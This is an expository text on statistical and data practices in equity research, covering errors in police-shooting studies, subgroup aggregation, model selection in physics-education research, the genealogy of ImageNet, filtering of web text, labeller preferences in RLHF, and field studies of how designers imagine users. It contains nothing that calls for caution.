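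Fryer thinks the population ratios don't prove bias, because they ignore the circumstances of each shooting. He also concedes that a study of police encounters can miss bias in who encounters the police in the first place. In New York, 58 percent of recorded street stops between 2003 and 2013 were of Black people, who made up 25.5 percent of residents. Fryer's rule of thumb is that this looks like clear bias if police stop people for no particular reason, but is only slight evidence of bias if they are trying to prevent violent crime. An analyst therefore needs some view of why police stop people to choose the right population to compare the stops with.

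Johnson, Tress and colleagues (2019), in *Officer characteristics and racial disparities in fatal officer-involved shootings*, made a more basic mistake. Their data contained only people whom police had shot dead. They predicted the race of the person killed from such things as the officer's race and the local population, and reported no disparity against Black or Hispanic people and, "if anything", one against White people. The political scientists Knox and Mummolo (2019), in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, replied that data of this kind cannot support any such conclusion. The study estimated the probability that a person was Black given that police had shot them, but the claim concerned the probability that police would shoot someone given that they were Black. Bayes' rule connects the two:

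P(shot | Black) / P(shot | White) = [P(Black | shot) / P(White | shot)] × [P(White) / P(Black)]

Here P(White) and P(Black) are the shares of all police encounters that involve each group. The dataset did not contain these shares. Suppose police killed 50 White and 30 Black people. If they had 100,000 encounters with each group, they killed 5 White and 3 Black people per 10,000 encounters. If they had 100,000 encounters with White people and 30,000 with Black people, the rates were 5 for White people and 10 for Black people. The same 80 deaths can therefore be consistent with a disparity in either direction.

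The journal PNAS initially rejected the critique. According to *Research Briefs* (2020), from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA), Johnson and his co-authors then conceded that they could not support their claim about White and Black officers, but said their findings "largely stand unchanged". Knox and Mummolo appealed, and the journal published their letter in January 2020. By July, Johnson and his co-authors had retracted their article, saying they should have restricted their conclusions to people whom police had fatally shot. In *A widely touted study found no evidence of racism in police shootings*, Knox and Mummolo (2020) welcomed the retraction and attributed it to the errors rather than to politics. The data could not show whether police are biased, so the retraction is not evidence that they are.

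### Grouping people

The average for a broad category mostly reflects its largest subgroups. In 2016, the American college enrolment rate was 67 percent for all Asian young people and 23 percent for those of Burmese origin. If people of Burmese origin made up 5 percent of the category and everyone else enrolled at a rate of 69.3 percent, the total would be 0.95 × 69.3 + 0.05 × 23, or 67 percent. Leaving the Burmese group out would raise the total by only about two points, so nobody could detect the group's low rate from it. Grouping by region would not solve the problem, because the rate was 68 percent for Vietnamese and 39 percent for Hmong young people, both in the Southeast Asian group.

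British degree results have the same problem. In figures that Castillo and Gillborn quote, 79.6 percent of White students earned a first or upper second, the two highest classes of degree, compared with 66.0 percent of Black and minority ethnic students. The gap was 13.6 percentage points, but the gap between White and Black students was almost twice as large. A university could narrow the combined gap by improving the results of other minorities, with no change for Black students.

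Splitting people into smaller groups makes each average less reliable. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* deals with this using a method that has the forbidding name of multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. Its researchers had test results from 16,810 students in 493 American physics courses. They put students into groups according to every race and ethnicity they reported, so that those who chose both White and Korean, for example, formed one group. In simplified form, the model is:

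score = overall level + effects of each identity + u + individual difference

The term u is whatever is distinctive about the group beyond the sum of its identities. An ordinary regression would estimate a separate interaction for each combination, with very unstable results for small groups. MAIHDA instead assumes that the u values come from one bell curve, whose width the model estimates, and pulls each group towards what its identities predict. A group of n students keeps a share of its own deviation equal to roughly

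nσ²ᵤ / (nσ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ)

where σ²ᵤ is the variance between groups and σ²ₑ the variance within them. If σ²ᵤ were one hundredth of σ²ₑ, a group of 20 would keep 17 percent of its deviation and a group of 250 would keep 71 percent.

Asian students as a single category averaged 43.2 percent before the course and 57.6 percent after it. But the predicted averages for 19 Asian subgroups ranged from 49.5 to 64.9 percent after the course. This spread of 15.4 points was larger than the average student's gain over the semester. It had been 15.8 points at the start, so the courses hardly changed it. On average, a subgroup differed from the single category by 4.0 points, or between four and five weeks of learning.

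The wide spread is good evidence that the single category conceals differences, but the details are less certain. The highest-scoring subgroup had only 20 students. The platform recorded only "Asian" until 2022 and the subgroups afterwards, so the comparison between the subgroups and the single category involves different students in different years. The study also reports that 15 subgroups clearly differed from the category after the course. This is hard to reconcile with its table, where the 95 percent intervals of 13 of the 19 subgroups include the category's value of 57.6.

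Groups can also be very similar even when their averages are far apart. Before the researchers added any predictors, racial and ethnic group accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in scores and course for 10.3 percent. An instructor could therefore infer very little about a student's likely score from the student's group. The researchers replaced the subgroups' names with numbers to avoid ranking them. This prevents readers from drawing on stereotypes, but also from learning which students might need help.

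### Controlling for earlier attainment

Researchers often control for earlier marks, which means comparing pupils who started at the same level. Suppose group A averages 60 marks at age 11 and 65 at age 16, while group B averages 50 and then 55. If each extra mark at 11 goes with one extra mark at 16, a regression that controls for the earlier marks will show no gap between the groups. But group B is still ten marks behind at 16, when marks affect what pupils can do next.

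If unequal primary schools caused the gap in attainment at 11, a regression that adjusts for attainment at that age removes part of the inequality the researcher set out to study. Castillo and Gillborn call this "controlling away" racism, and they report criticism of British research that makes this adjustment. Statisticians call the earlier mark a mediator, meaning a step on the path from cause to outcome.

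Adjusting for where pupils started is necessary for other questions, such as whether secondary schools widened the gap, or how two teaching methods compare when the classes began at different levels. Van Dusen and Nissen (2021), in *How statistical model development can obscure inequities in STEM student outcomes*, distinguish equality of learning, in which students with similar preparation reach the same level, from equality of outcomes, in which groups finish with the same average. The imaginary secondary schools achieve equality of learning but not equality of outcomes.

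*Investigating society's educational debts due to racism and sexism in student attitudes* (Nissen, Her Many Horses and Van Dusen, 2021) describes three studies in which differences before a physics course explained the racial gap in knowledge after it. This suggests that the courses did not create the gap, but it does not show that the students had equal opportunities. Readers are less likely to draw that conclusion if a report gives both the raw and adjusted gaps.

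Controls can hide bias in a different way when the people under study supply the data. In New York's raw figures, police were more than 50 percent more likely to use some force in stops of Black and Hispanic people than in stops of White people. When Fryer adjusted for 125 variables, including the precinct and the civilian's behaviour, the odds for Black people fell to about 18 percent above those for White people. But the officers themselves reported that behaviour. If they exaggerated how threatening Black people were, some of their bias would be counted as a legitimate reason for force.

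### The reference category

A regression normally compares every group with one reference category, which in American education research is often White men. The choice affects which comparisons readers see but not the model's predictions. Van Dusen and Nissen's data on physics courses with collaborative teaching illustrate this. A student's gain is the score after the course minus the score before it, in percentage points.

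| | Average gain | Compared with White men | Compared with Black women | Compared with the average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 22.1 | 0 | +4.3 | +2.4 |
| White women | 22.9 | +0.8 | +5.1 | +3.2 |
| Black men | 16.2 | −5.9 | −1.6 | −3.6 |
| Black women | 17.8 | −4.3 | 0 | −2.0 |

Using White men as the reference group presents Black students as falling short of a standard, while using Black women presents White students as having an advantage that someone might want to explain. The table also compares Black women with Black men, which a regression with White men as the reference does not do directly. The difference between these two groups has a standard error of about 2.1 points, ignoring the grouping of students into courses, so it could easily be due to chance. Standard errors for the other comparisons also grow when the reference group is small.

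Arellano argues in *Questioning the Science* that using White students as the comparison group perpetuates White supremacy whatever the results. This goes too far, because finding out whether a university serves Black students worse than White students requires comparing them. Her narrower complaint, that the most privileged group becomes the norm and everyone else a deviation from it, is fair for many tables.

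One alternative, used by Nissen and colleagues, is to give White its own term in the model, alongside Black, Asian and Hispanic. The baseline is then a man with none of these identities, who represents no real group, so readers have to add several terms to get a prediction for anyone. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* codes each identity as 0.5 when a student has it and −0.5 otherwise, which also avoids a default group. Comparing everyone with the overall average is simpler, but the result depends on how the average is calculated. The table's average gives the four groups equal weight. If each student counted equally, the average would be 22.1, exactly the figure for White men, because about 95 percent of these students are White.

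### Four rules for choosing a model

Van Dusen and Nissen's reanalysis examines which variables and interactions to include in the first place. They returned to one of their own datasets, with 15,267 students in introductory physics courses, and applied four rules that education researchers use:

- Theory: keep every variable that researchers had expected to matter.
- Statistical significance: keep only variables with a p-value below 0.05.
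- Variance explained: keep adding variables while each step explains at least another 1 percent of the variation.
- Information criterion: choose the model with the lowest AICc, a score that weighs fit against complexity.

The usual formula for AICc, the corrected Akaike information criterion, is

AICc = 2k − 2 ln L + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the fitted model makes the data. Lower scores are better. The last term corrects for small samples and almost vanishes here. An extra variable thus adds about 2 to the score and has to raise ln L by more than 1 to justify itself.

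Each rule led to a different model. The main coefficients were as follows, in percentage points of gain, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Significance | Variance explained | AICc | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men in lectures | 19.7 (0.8) | 17.2 (1.6) | 16.9 (1.7) | 16.7 (1.7) |
| Collaborative teaching | left out | 3.1 (1.6) | 3.6 (1.7) | 3.9 (1.8) |
| Woman | −1.9 (0.4) | −1.9 (0.4) | −1.4 (1.2) | −1.4 (1.2) |
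| Asian | −1.9 (0.5) | −1.9 (0.5) | −2.6 (2.1) | −2.6 (2.1) |
| Black | −5.9 (1.1) | −5.9 (1.1) | −6.2 (4.3) | −6.2 (4.3) |
| Hispanic | −4.2 (0.5) | −4.2 (0.5) | −3.3 (1.6) | −3.3 (1.6) |
| Woman × Black | left out | left out | 4.6 (5.2) | 4.6 (5.2) |

The meaning of the "Black" coefficient differs between models. In the two simpler models, it is an average difference across men and women and both teaching methods. In the AICc and theory models, which include 16 interactions among race, gender and teaching method, it refers only to Black men in lectures. There were 28 of them, so the standard error is four times as large.

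The significance rule did some damage by removing collaborative teaching, which had a p-value of 0.054 but an estimated benefit of 3.1 points. Without that variable, the model predicts that White men gain 19.7 points whether they are taught by lecture or collaboratively. They actually gained 16.7 in lectures and 22.1 in collaborative courses. As the paper points out, an administrator might read the model as a reason not to pay for collaborative teaching. The danger the paper emphasises most is that the rule could remove race or gender, but all of those variables passed.

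Van Dusen and Nissen prefer the AICc model, partly because its predicted gain for White men in lectures, 16.9 points, is close to the observed gain. The variance-explained model, which they reject, predicts 17.2, which is almost as close. The AICc model also performs badly for Black men in lectures, predicting a gain of 10.7 points when they gained 20.3. Raw averages are a crude test because they do not adjust for earlier scores or for differences between courses, but that also weakens Van Dusen and Nissen's use of them to support the AICc model.

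All 16 interactions are very uncertain, with p-values above 0.3. Overlapping terms can matter together even when no single one is precise, but these estimates give little support for claims about particular groups. For instance, the paper reports that the model indicates racism and sexism did less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. But the interaction between being a woman and being Black, which applies to lectures, has a 95 percent interval from about −6 to 15 points, which is compatible with a combined effect much smaller or considerably larger than the sum.

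The AICc scores also seem to be wrong. Adding each class's average earlier score to the preferred model raised its AICc by 4.7. The paper reports using maximum likelihood, under which an extra variable cannot reduce the maximised likelihood and so can raise AICc by no more than about 2. The most likely explanation is that the software used its default method, restricted maximum likelihood, whose scores are not comparable between models with different variables. With these data, that method would favour terms with large standard errors, which most of the interactions have. The simpler model might therefore have the lower AICc in a correct comparison, but checking this would require refitting both models.

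None of the four models tests whether racism caused the gaps, because the data contain no measure of how teachers, classmates or earlier schools treated the students. Van Dusen and Nissen assume that it did, and Nissen and colleagues adopt a definition under which racial disparities result from discrimination. The effect of collaborative teaching is also uncertain, since only 34 courses used lectures and nobody assigned the teaching methods at random.

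### What QuantCrit adds to ordinary statistics

Most of these lessons are standard, and none of the objections below depends on critical race theory. *Conditional probability and police shootings* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes a political scientist who explained the error in the shootings study as an inverted conditional probability. In lecture slides, Knox and Mummolo call it selection on the dependent variable, or studying only cases where the event occurred. Statistics courses also teach the risks of pooling unlike groups and controlling for mediators, and the American Statistical Association has criticised reliance on significance thresholds.

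Researchers still often ignore such advice. Van Dusen and Nissen reviewed 60 articles from six journals on science, engineering and mathematics education, and 38 reported no explicit rule for choosing a model. Only six gave sample sizes by both race and gender. Black women made up 2 percent of the samples in those six. At that rate, a typical study would need about 1,000 students to include 20 Black women, and fewer than half of the 60 articles had samples that large.

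QuantCrit gives researchers a reason to check whom a technically acceptable analysis leaves out. *Associations between learning assistants, passing introductory physics, and equity* (Van Dusen and Nissen, 2020) describes a study of how many students failed or withdrew from science courses. The rates were 22 percent for White students, 40 percent for African American students and 43 percent for Native American students, but the study's predictive models did not include race or gender. The models could show whether a teaching method reduced the overall rate, but not whether it narrowed the gap between racial groups.

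It has also led Van Dusen and Nissen to revise their own categories. In the physics dataset, they had grouped transgender students with women and put students of more than one race into the smallest of those students' racial groups. In later work, they used a separate variable for each identity with at least 20 students and let a student have more than one identity.

QuantCrit does not provide a way to decide whether a pattern is real, and a commitment to finding certain patterns can affect that decision. Van Dusen and Nissen recommend choosing models with AICc rather than stricter criteria, partly because its smaller penalty makes interactions between race and gender more likely to stay in the model. With about 14,000 students, the Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, would add a penalty of roughly 9.5 points for each extra variable instead of 2. Wanting to examine the interactions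 is a good reason to put them in the model, but if researchers choose a criterion because it tends to keep interactions, the fact that it kept them is weak evidence that they exist.

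## Histories and content studies of datasets

Van Dusen and Nissen could regroup the students in their physics data because they knew how the dataset was built. People who download a dataset to train an image classifier or a chatbot seldom know this, and have to reconstruct its creators' choices from old papers, labelling instructions and the items themselves.

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, called this kind of work a genealogy of machine learning data. Earlier critics had mostly examined who was in the data, and found a bias towards White, male and Western people. A genealogist asks why somebody created the dataset, whose values shaped its contents, and who did the labour. Denton, Hanna and three of their co-authors applied the method to ImageNet in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), and treated datasets as infrastructure. The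 comparison is apt because thousands of people build on a popular dataset without looking into how it was made.

### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that computer vision researchers announced in 2009. A subset of it became the standard test of progress in image recognition in the 2010s. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that included some of ImageNet's creators, describes how it was built. The creators wanted to illustrate English nouns, so they took their vocabulary from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, where a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. Because WordNet describes the language, it also contained slurs and words for things nobody can see.

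For each noun, the creators queried several image search engines in several languages. Only about a tenth of the images such engines returned were correct, so the creators paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a noun, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and clicked on every image that contained what the noun named. Images that enough workers agreed on went into the dataset.

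This works well for "Burmese cat". For "philanthropist", it meant asking workers which people looked like philanthropists, and they could reject a picture but not the category. The creators required more agreement for categories that were harder to recognize by sight, which left some of those categories with few or no pictures. The branch for people still had 2,832 categories and nearly 1.2 million images.

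ImageNet's creators removed any category that WordNet's definition marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but many offensive categories remained. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) recounts the criticism. In 2019, Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew attention to abusive and outdated labels for people, and to labels such as "debtor" and "snob" that no photograph can establish. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the dataset contained pornographic images and images of nude minors.

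By then Yang and colleagues had already begun cleaning up the categories. They had asked 12 graduate students from four countries, all in their department, to flag every category that was offensive or that, like those for religion or sexual orientation, might offend if misapplied. The students flagged 1,593. The team then dropped another 1,081 that were not visual enough, which left 158, or about 6 percent of the original list. They acknowledged that a "safe" label was only inoffensive, and that inferring it from a picture might still be impossible or unethical.

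Luccioni and Crawford examined the cleaned version of ImageNet, released in 2021, and found that much of the problematic content remained. The remaining categories included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. Categories had been judged visual by how easily the word calls up an image. "Grandma" calls one up at once, but a photograph of an old woman doesn't show whether she has grandchildren. All the pictures under "rapper" were of Black men. Another 25,593 images from deleted categories were still in the dataset because they had a second label.

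Few developers adopted the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models from a public library, all trained on the full ImageNet. Only one had used the cleaned version, though just 20 of the models were newer than its release. Copies of the 2011 version circulated elsewhere, and Google and Microsoft had their own variants. Luccioni and Crawford could not find out how many commercial products used any of them.

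After Prabhu and Birhane criticized another collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, its creators withdrew it altogether. In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane attributes both datasets' problems to what she calls the WordNet effect, in which anything built from a source of categories inherits that source's unexamined assumptions.

### What dataset papers leave out

ImageNet is one case, and critics chose it because it was famous. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues looked for patterns across the field in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021). They gathered about 500 computer vision datasets and closely read a sample of 114 publications, which described 113 datasets. They coded what each publication reported about collecting and labelling the data, then looked for the values behind it. They concluded that dataset creators favour

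- efficiency over care,
- universality over context,
- impartiality over positionality, and
- work on models over work on data.

ImageNet fits most of this description. Search engines and piecework made it fast to build. Its creators wanted one vocabulary for everything, and they treated agreement among workers as a sign that a label was correct, whoever the workers were.

Scheuerman and colleagues studied what people wrote, which may differ from what they did. Neff and her co-authors observed data scientists arguing at length about choices that a short paper might not mention. However, later users have only the paper to go on, so an unrecorded debate is of little use to them.

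### Filtering web text for language models

Most language model developers build their training data by starting with text that overlaps Common Crawl, a series of monthly snapshots of the web, and deleting most of it. When *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced a well-known set of filters, the filters kept 13 percent of the text.

One popular filter is a classifier that scores web pages for "quality". *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes how developers pick a small set of texts they consider good, train a classifier to tell these from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages with the highest scores. The choice of examples reflects their assumptions about what makes writing good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large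 Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that filters trained on such sources tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Other filters are meant to remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested whether filters of both kinds remove mentions of some groups of people more than others. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl and used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and origin of the people named in them. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table below shows five of the seven filters they applied, and its last column is calculated from their counts.

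| Filter | Western men removed | Post-colonial men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| Word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Word list, hate speech | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
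| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality, compared with Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that the harm filters removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. This is nearly always true in their data, but the overall effect is tiny. Men accounted for almost four-fifths of the mentions before any filtering. The harm filters raised that share by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and the quality filters reduced it. Men's share of mentions therefore depends far more on what people write on the web than on the filters.

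The averages may hide larger effects on particular groups. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that occupation was not among the five most common in the data. The method also counts only people notable enough for Wikidata, so it provides little evidence of how the filters affect writing by or about everyone else.

The harm filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. Another common classifier flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Quality was a poor proxy for harmlessness. The quality filter based on Reddit links kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69.3 percent of those the harm filters had flagged, so filtering increased the share of flagged sentences in the text.

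### Whose preferences train an assistant

After a language model has learned from web text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a term that does not specify which people give the feedback.

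*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an influential early assistant whose preference data largely reflected the views of the company's own researchers. The researchers stated that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the labelling instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against prospective labellers if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. This is a reasonable way to get consistent work, but it would be a mistake to treat the resulting data as evidence of what people in general want, because the selection had already removed some of the disagreement.

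Much less is public about current systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and lists who these workers are as an open question in the field. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the creators of two widely used public datasets replaced human labellers with GPT-4 because the human labels were of low quality.

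It is also unclear whether the labels record preferences at all. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such answers in two preference datasets. When they dropped the most inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Dropping any labellers would flip some close votes, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so they would not cancel out in a larger sample. The verdict on the flipped prompts depended on whose answers were counted, though the flips don't show which verdict was right.

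*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows why recruiting a more representative group of labellers is not a sufficient remedy. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. The researchers generated the answers with a language model and curated three of the four by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The opposing values included religious tradition against secular reasoning, and personal freedom against economic and physical security. The researchers then scored each person by averaging that person's choices.

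In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answers but varied widely, so a person's country predicted their preferences poorly. The language models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers, after finding it 80 to 91 percent accurate on examples they had labelled themselves. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the models' range.

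Labellers of preference data usually choose among answers that a model has written. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained even one traditional answer. A religious labeller who wants spiritual comfort after a bereavement cannot express that preference by choosing among four secular replies. Four standard training methods failed to learn such preferences even from PRISM, a dataset with demographically balanced labellers.

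Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent, and training on the new sets worked much better. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons. Their test used two dimensions of value from the World Values Survey, so it shows that the usual data miss these differences, but not that the new data capture all the others.

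### From the data to the model

A trained model may not reproduce the assumptions in its data. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* argues that ImageNet's biases pass into later models even when developers replace its categories. This is plausible because developers often adapt networks trained on ImageNet to other tasks, but examining the dataset's labels can't confirm it.

Checking a dataset for offensive labels can also miss a problem. ImageNet's popular subset of 1,000 categories has only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. None of these labels is offensive, yet Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cisse, whose research Yang and colleagues cite, found errors consistent with racial stereotypes in models trained on the subset.

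The effects of text filters are just as hard to guess. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that filtering pages by comparing them with Wikipedia improves performance on other tasks but does not necessarily make a model especially good at predicting Wikipedia-like text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found training "surprisingly resilient" to text that filters would normally discard. Neither result shows how a model treats the people whose writing a filter removed, and Stranisci and Hardmeier left the effect on trained models to future work.

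To find out how a dataset's contents affect a model, researchers have to train models on different versions of the data and compare them. *FineVision* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Angéline Pouget and colleagues that did this with models trained on captioned images. Keeping only English captions made the models worse at understanding other cultures and at recognising images from poorer households. It also raised their scores on Western-centred tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the filter had improved the models.

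### How dataset design can expose people

A dataset can also harm the people in it, whatever a model learns from it. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) examine this risk in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, using a project of their own. A journalist had asked the lead author to analyse a year of videos from a very successful Dutch family vlog, a channel on which parents earn money by filming their home life. The journalist wanted evidence for stricter regulation, including how often the children appeared, what emotions they showed and how often they were partly undressed. Collecting this evidence would subject the same children to more scrutiny.

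Each step involved some version of this problem:

- Scale. Studying one channel would concentrate attention on a few identifiable children, while studying every Dutch family vlog would put many more under surveillance. The team chose four channels.
- Selection. They picked channels with high engagement, because regulators care about what platforms reward. This meant examining children who were already heavily exposed, and the results could not stand for family vlogs in general.
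- Unit of analysis. Thumbnails would miss many appearances, so the team sampled individual frames. At one frame a second, a ten-minute video would yield 600 separate judgements about a child. They decided to record only whether any child was present. Tracking each child could have shown that one sibling worked more than another, but it would have required a database of children's faces.
- Release. A screenshot would make a strong case to regulators and would also preserve a private moment in the academic record. The team planned to publish only totals for each channel, without names or images, and to delete the videos afterwards.

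They paused the project before running the analysis. They reasoned carefully about a single case but did not measure whether any choice made a child safer. Their account still shows that "the data are already public" is a weak defence, because a searchable record of a child's appearances is new even if every frame was already on YouTube.

### Datasheets and community governance

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, the best-known remedy for undocumented choices. In this standard document, a dataset's creators explain how they collected it so that others can judge whether it suits their purpose. Model cards document models in a similar way.

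Stranisci and Hardmeier's review of 55 technical reports on language models suggests that developers can easily adopt the format of datasheets and model cards without providing much information. These formats led at first to some thorough reports, but more recent ones tend to follow the template and describe their filtering only vaguely. Google's report on its Gemma models, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". A reader cannot tell from this which words or whose writing the company removed. The reports on ten of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention filtering for harmful content. The review shows how people fill in the documents, but not whether a good datasheet changes anyone's choice of data. The slow uptake of the cleaned ImageNet suggests that publishing better information, or even a better dataset,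 may not be enough to change that choice.

Another approach gives the people in the data some control over its use. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism or impaired vision. AI image generators often depict disabled people badly, and one way to improve the generators is to supply better pictures. But people have used such tools to create fake influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content, so the organisations had good reason to worry about how others might use their photographs.

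Each organisation assembled 400 annotated photographs of its members. The researchers interviewed the three project leads for about 90 minutes each, held a webinar on copyright and data governance, and then had the leads build a licence from parts. They started from Creative Commons, a family of standard licences with optional clauses that, for example, require credit or forbid commercial use. The organisations could add restrictions for particular industries, safeguarding requirements and commitments to respectful portrayal. Choksi and colleagues report that this made the decisions easier to understand and brought them closer to the organisations' values.

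The evidence comes from three people, two of whom had the disability in question, representing much larger memberships. Their organisations were paid to take part, and the project had asked them from the outset to release the finished datasets openly. They could therefore shape the terms of release, but release itself was already part of the arrangement. The participants also doubted that anyone could monitor or enforce the terms. A small charity would first have to discover that a company had trained a model on its photographs, and then find the money to act.

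## Field studies of the user that designers and platforms assume

The people who build a product have to imagine who will use it. Some run surveys or tests, and others picture themselves. This assumed user can affect details as small as the length of a wire. Designers rarely write down who they have in mind, so researchers have looked for these assumptions by working beside designers, interviewing them, and watching other people try to use their products.

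### Testing a computer on company staff

The sociologist Steve Woolgar spent 18 months inside a company that made microcomputers, mainly for education. He worked as a project manager's assistant while the company developed a new range, and described what he saw in a chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991). He called the process "configuring the user", meaning that the staff defined who the user was and limited what they could do. Labels on the case, for example, warned buyers that breaking the seal would void the warranty.

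Staff at the company Woolgar studied had no agreed description of the user. A technical writer asked the marketing staff which customers they were aiming at and found that they had no list. A woman in technical support recalled that engineers had once expected buyers to set up their machines by typing a long line of characters, which would have meant nothing to an average teacher. The company hoped to sell to primary schools, universities, businesses and government offices, yet its staff spoke of "the user" as if there were only one. Woolgar thinks the phrase persisted because it clearly separated insiders from outsiders and let a few employees claim to speak for the outsiders.

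The team responsible for the manuals wanted to test them on novices. Secrecy ruled out students from the local polytechnic, so the team recruited subjects through personal contacts in the company. The subjects were two night-shift workers from the factory, the team's own head, a technical writer, a psychologist working there temporarily, and Woolgar. A colleague had earlier scolded Woolgar for offering to take part, because she thought nobody inside the company could see the machine as a user would.

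The trials took place in the sitting room of a terraced house near the factory. The observers tried not to interfere, but they kept telling subjects how a real user would behave. One told a subject that a buyer would already know the machine had Windows, since that was a reason for buying it. In another trial, a woman called Ruth could not connect a printer and said she must be "extremely thick". The task turned out to be impossible because the staff had given her a lead for an older model.

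These trials improved the manual. When a subject misunderstood a diagram, for instance, a writer redrew it. But the company never wrote up the results in a final form, and Woolgar did not compare the company's picture of users with teachers in schools. His account is good evidence of how employees came to stand in for novices, but it doesn't show how much trouble this caused later. It also concentrates on what the company did to users. *Reconfiguring the user*, a reply based on fieldwork in software projects that involved users heavily, argues that users and employers also shape what designers do.

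### Scripts

Madeleine Akrich's *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992) describes how designers make assumptions about an object's users, including their skills, tastes and motives, and build them into the object. Akrich calls the result a script. One example is an Angolan hoe with two handles, which its makers designed for women who carry children on their backs. Users may not follow the script, so Akrich compares the user designers imagined with the people who actually receive the object.

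Her main example is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency developed for poorer countries. It had a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. When Akrich watched people use it in Africa, she found these problems:

- The wires had a fixed length and nonstandard plugs, so it was hard to fit the kit to rooms of different sizes.
- Shops outside the capital did not sell the right batteries or tubes.
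- The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year instead.
- The only switch was on the lamp, which usually hung out of reach.

Each decision had a sensible reason. Longer wires would have reduced performance, and the odd plugs and sealed batteries kept people from damaging the equipment. The designers' clients were the agency that donated the kits and the governments that received them, and both wanted something that would work anywhere. The kit therefore suited a user who would leave it alone. Nobody set out to exclude anyone, and Akrich admits that she saw nothing important about the plugs before she left Paris. A researcher who only read the plans or interviewed the designers could easily have missed them.

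Akrich contrasts the solar lighting kit with the petrol generators that youth groups ran in Senegalese villages. An official body bought the generators, and whoever borrowed or rented one paid for its fuel. The fuel tank made this arrangement easy because it separated the purchase cost from the running cost. A solar panel has no equivalent way to measure use. Two lighting devices can thus suit different arrangements among neighbours, although Akrich's case studies do not show how many villages used either one successfully.

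### Designing for everybody

In January 1994 a group in Amsterdam opened the Digital City, one of Europe's first community computer networks. The founders wanted to introduce the general public to the Internet and interest people in local politics. They offered free email, arranged the system like a town with a post office and a town hall, and put terminals in public places, including an old people's home. A survey that April found that only 9 percent of users were female.

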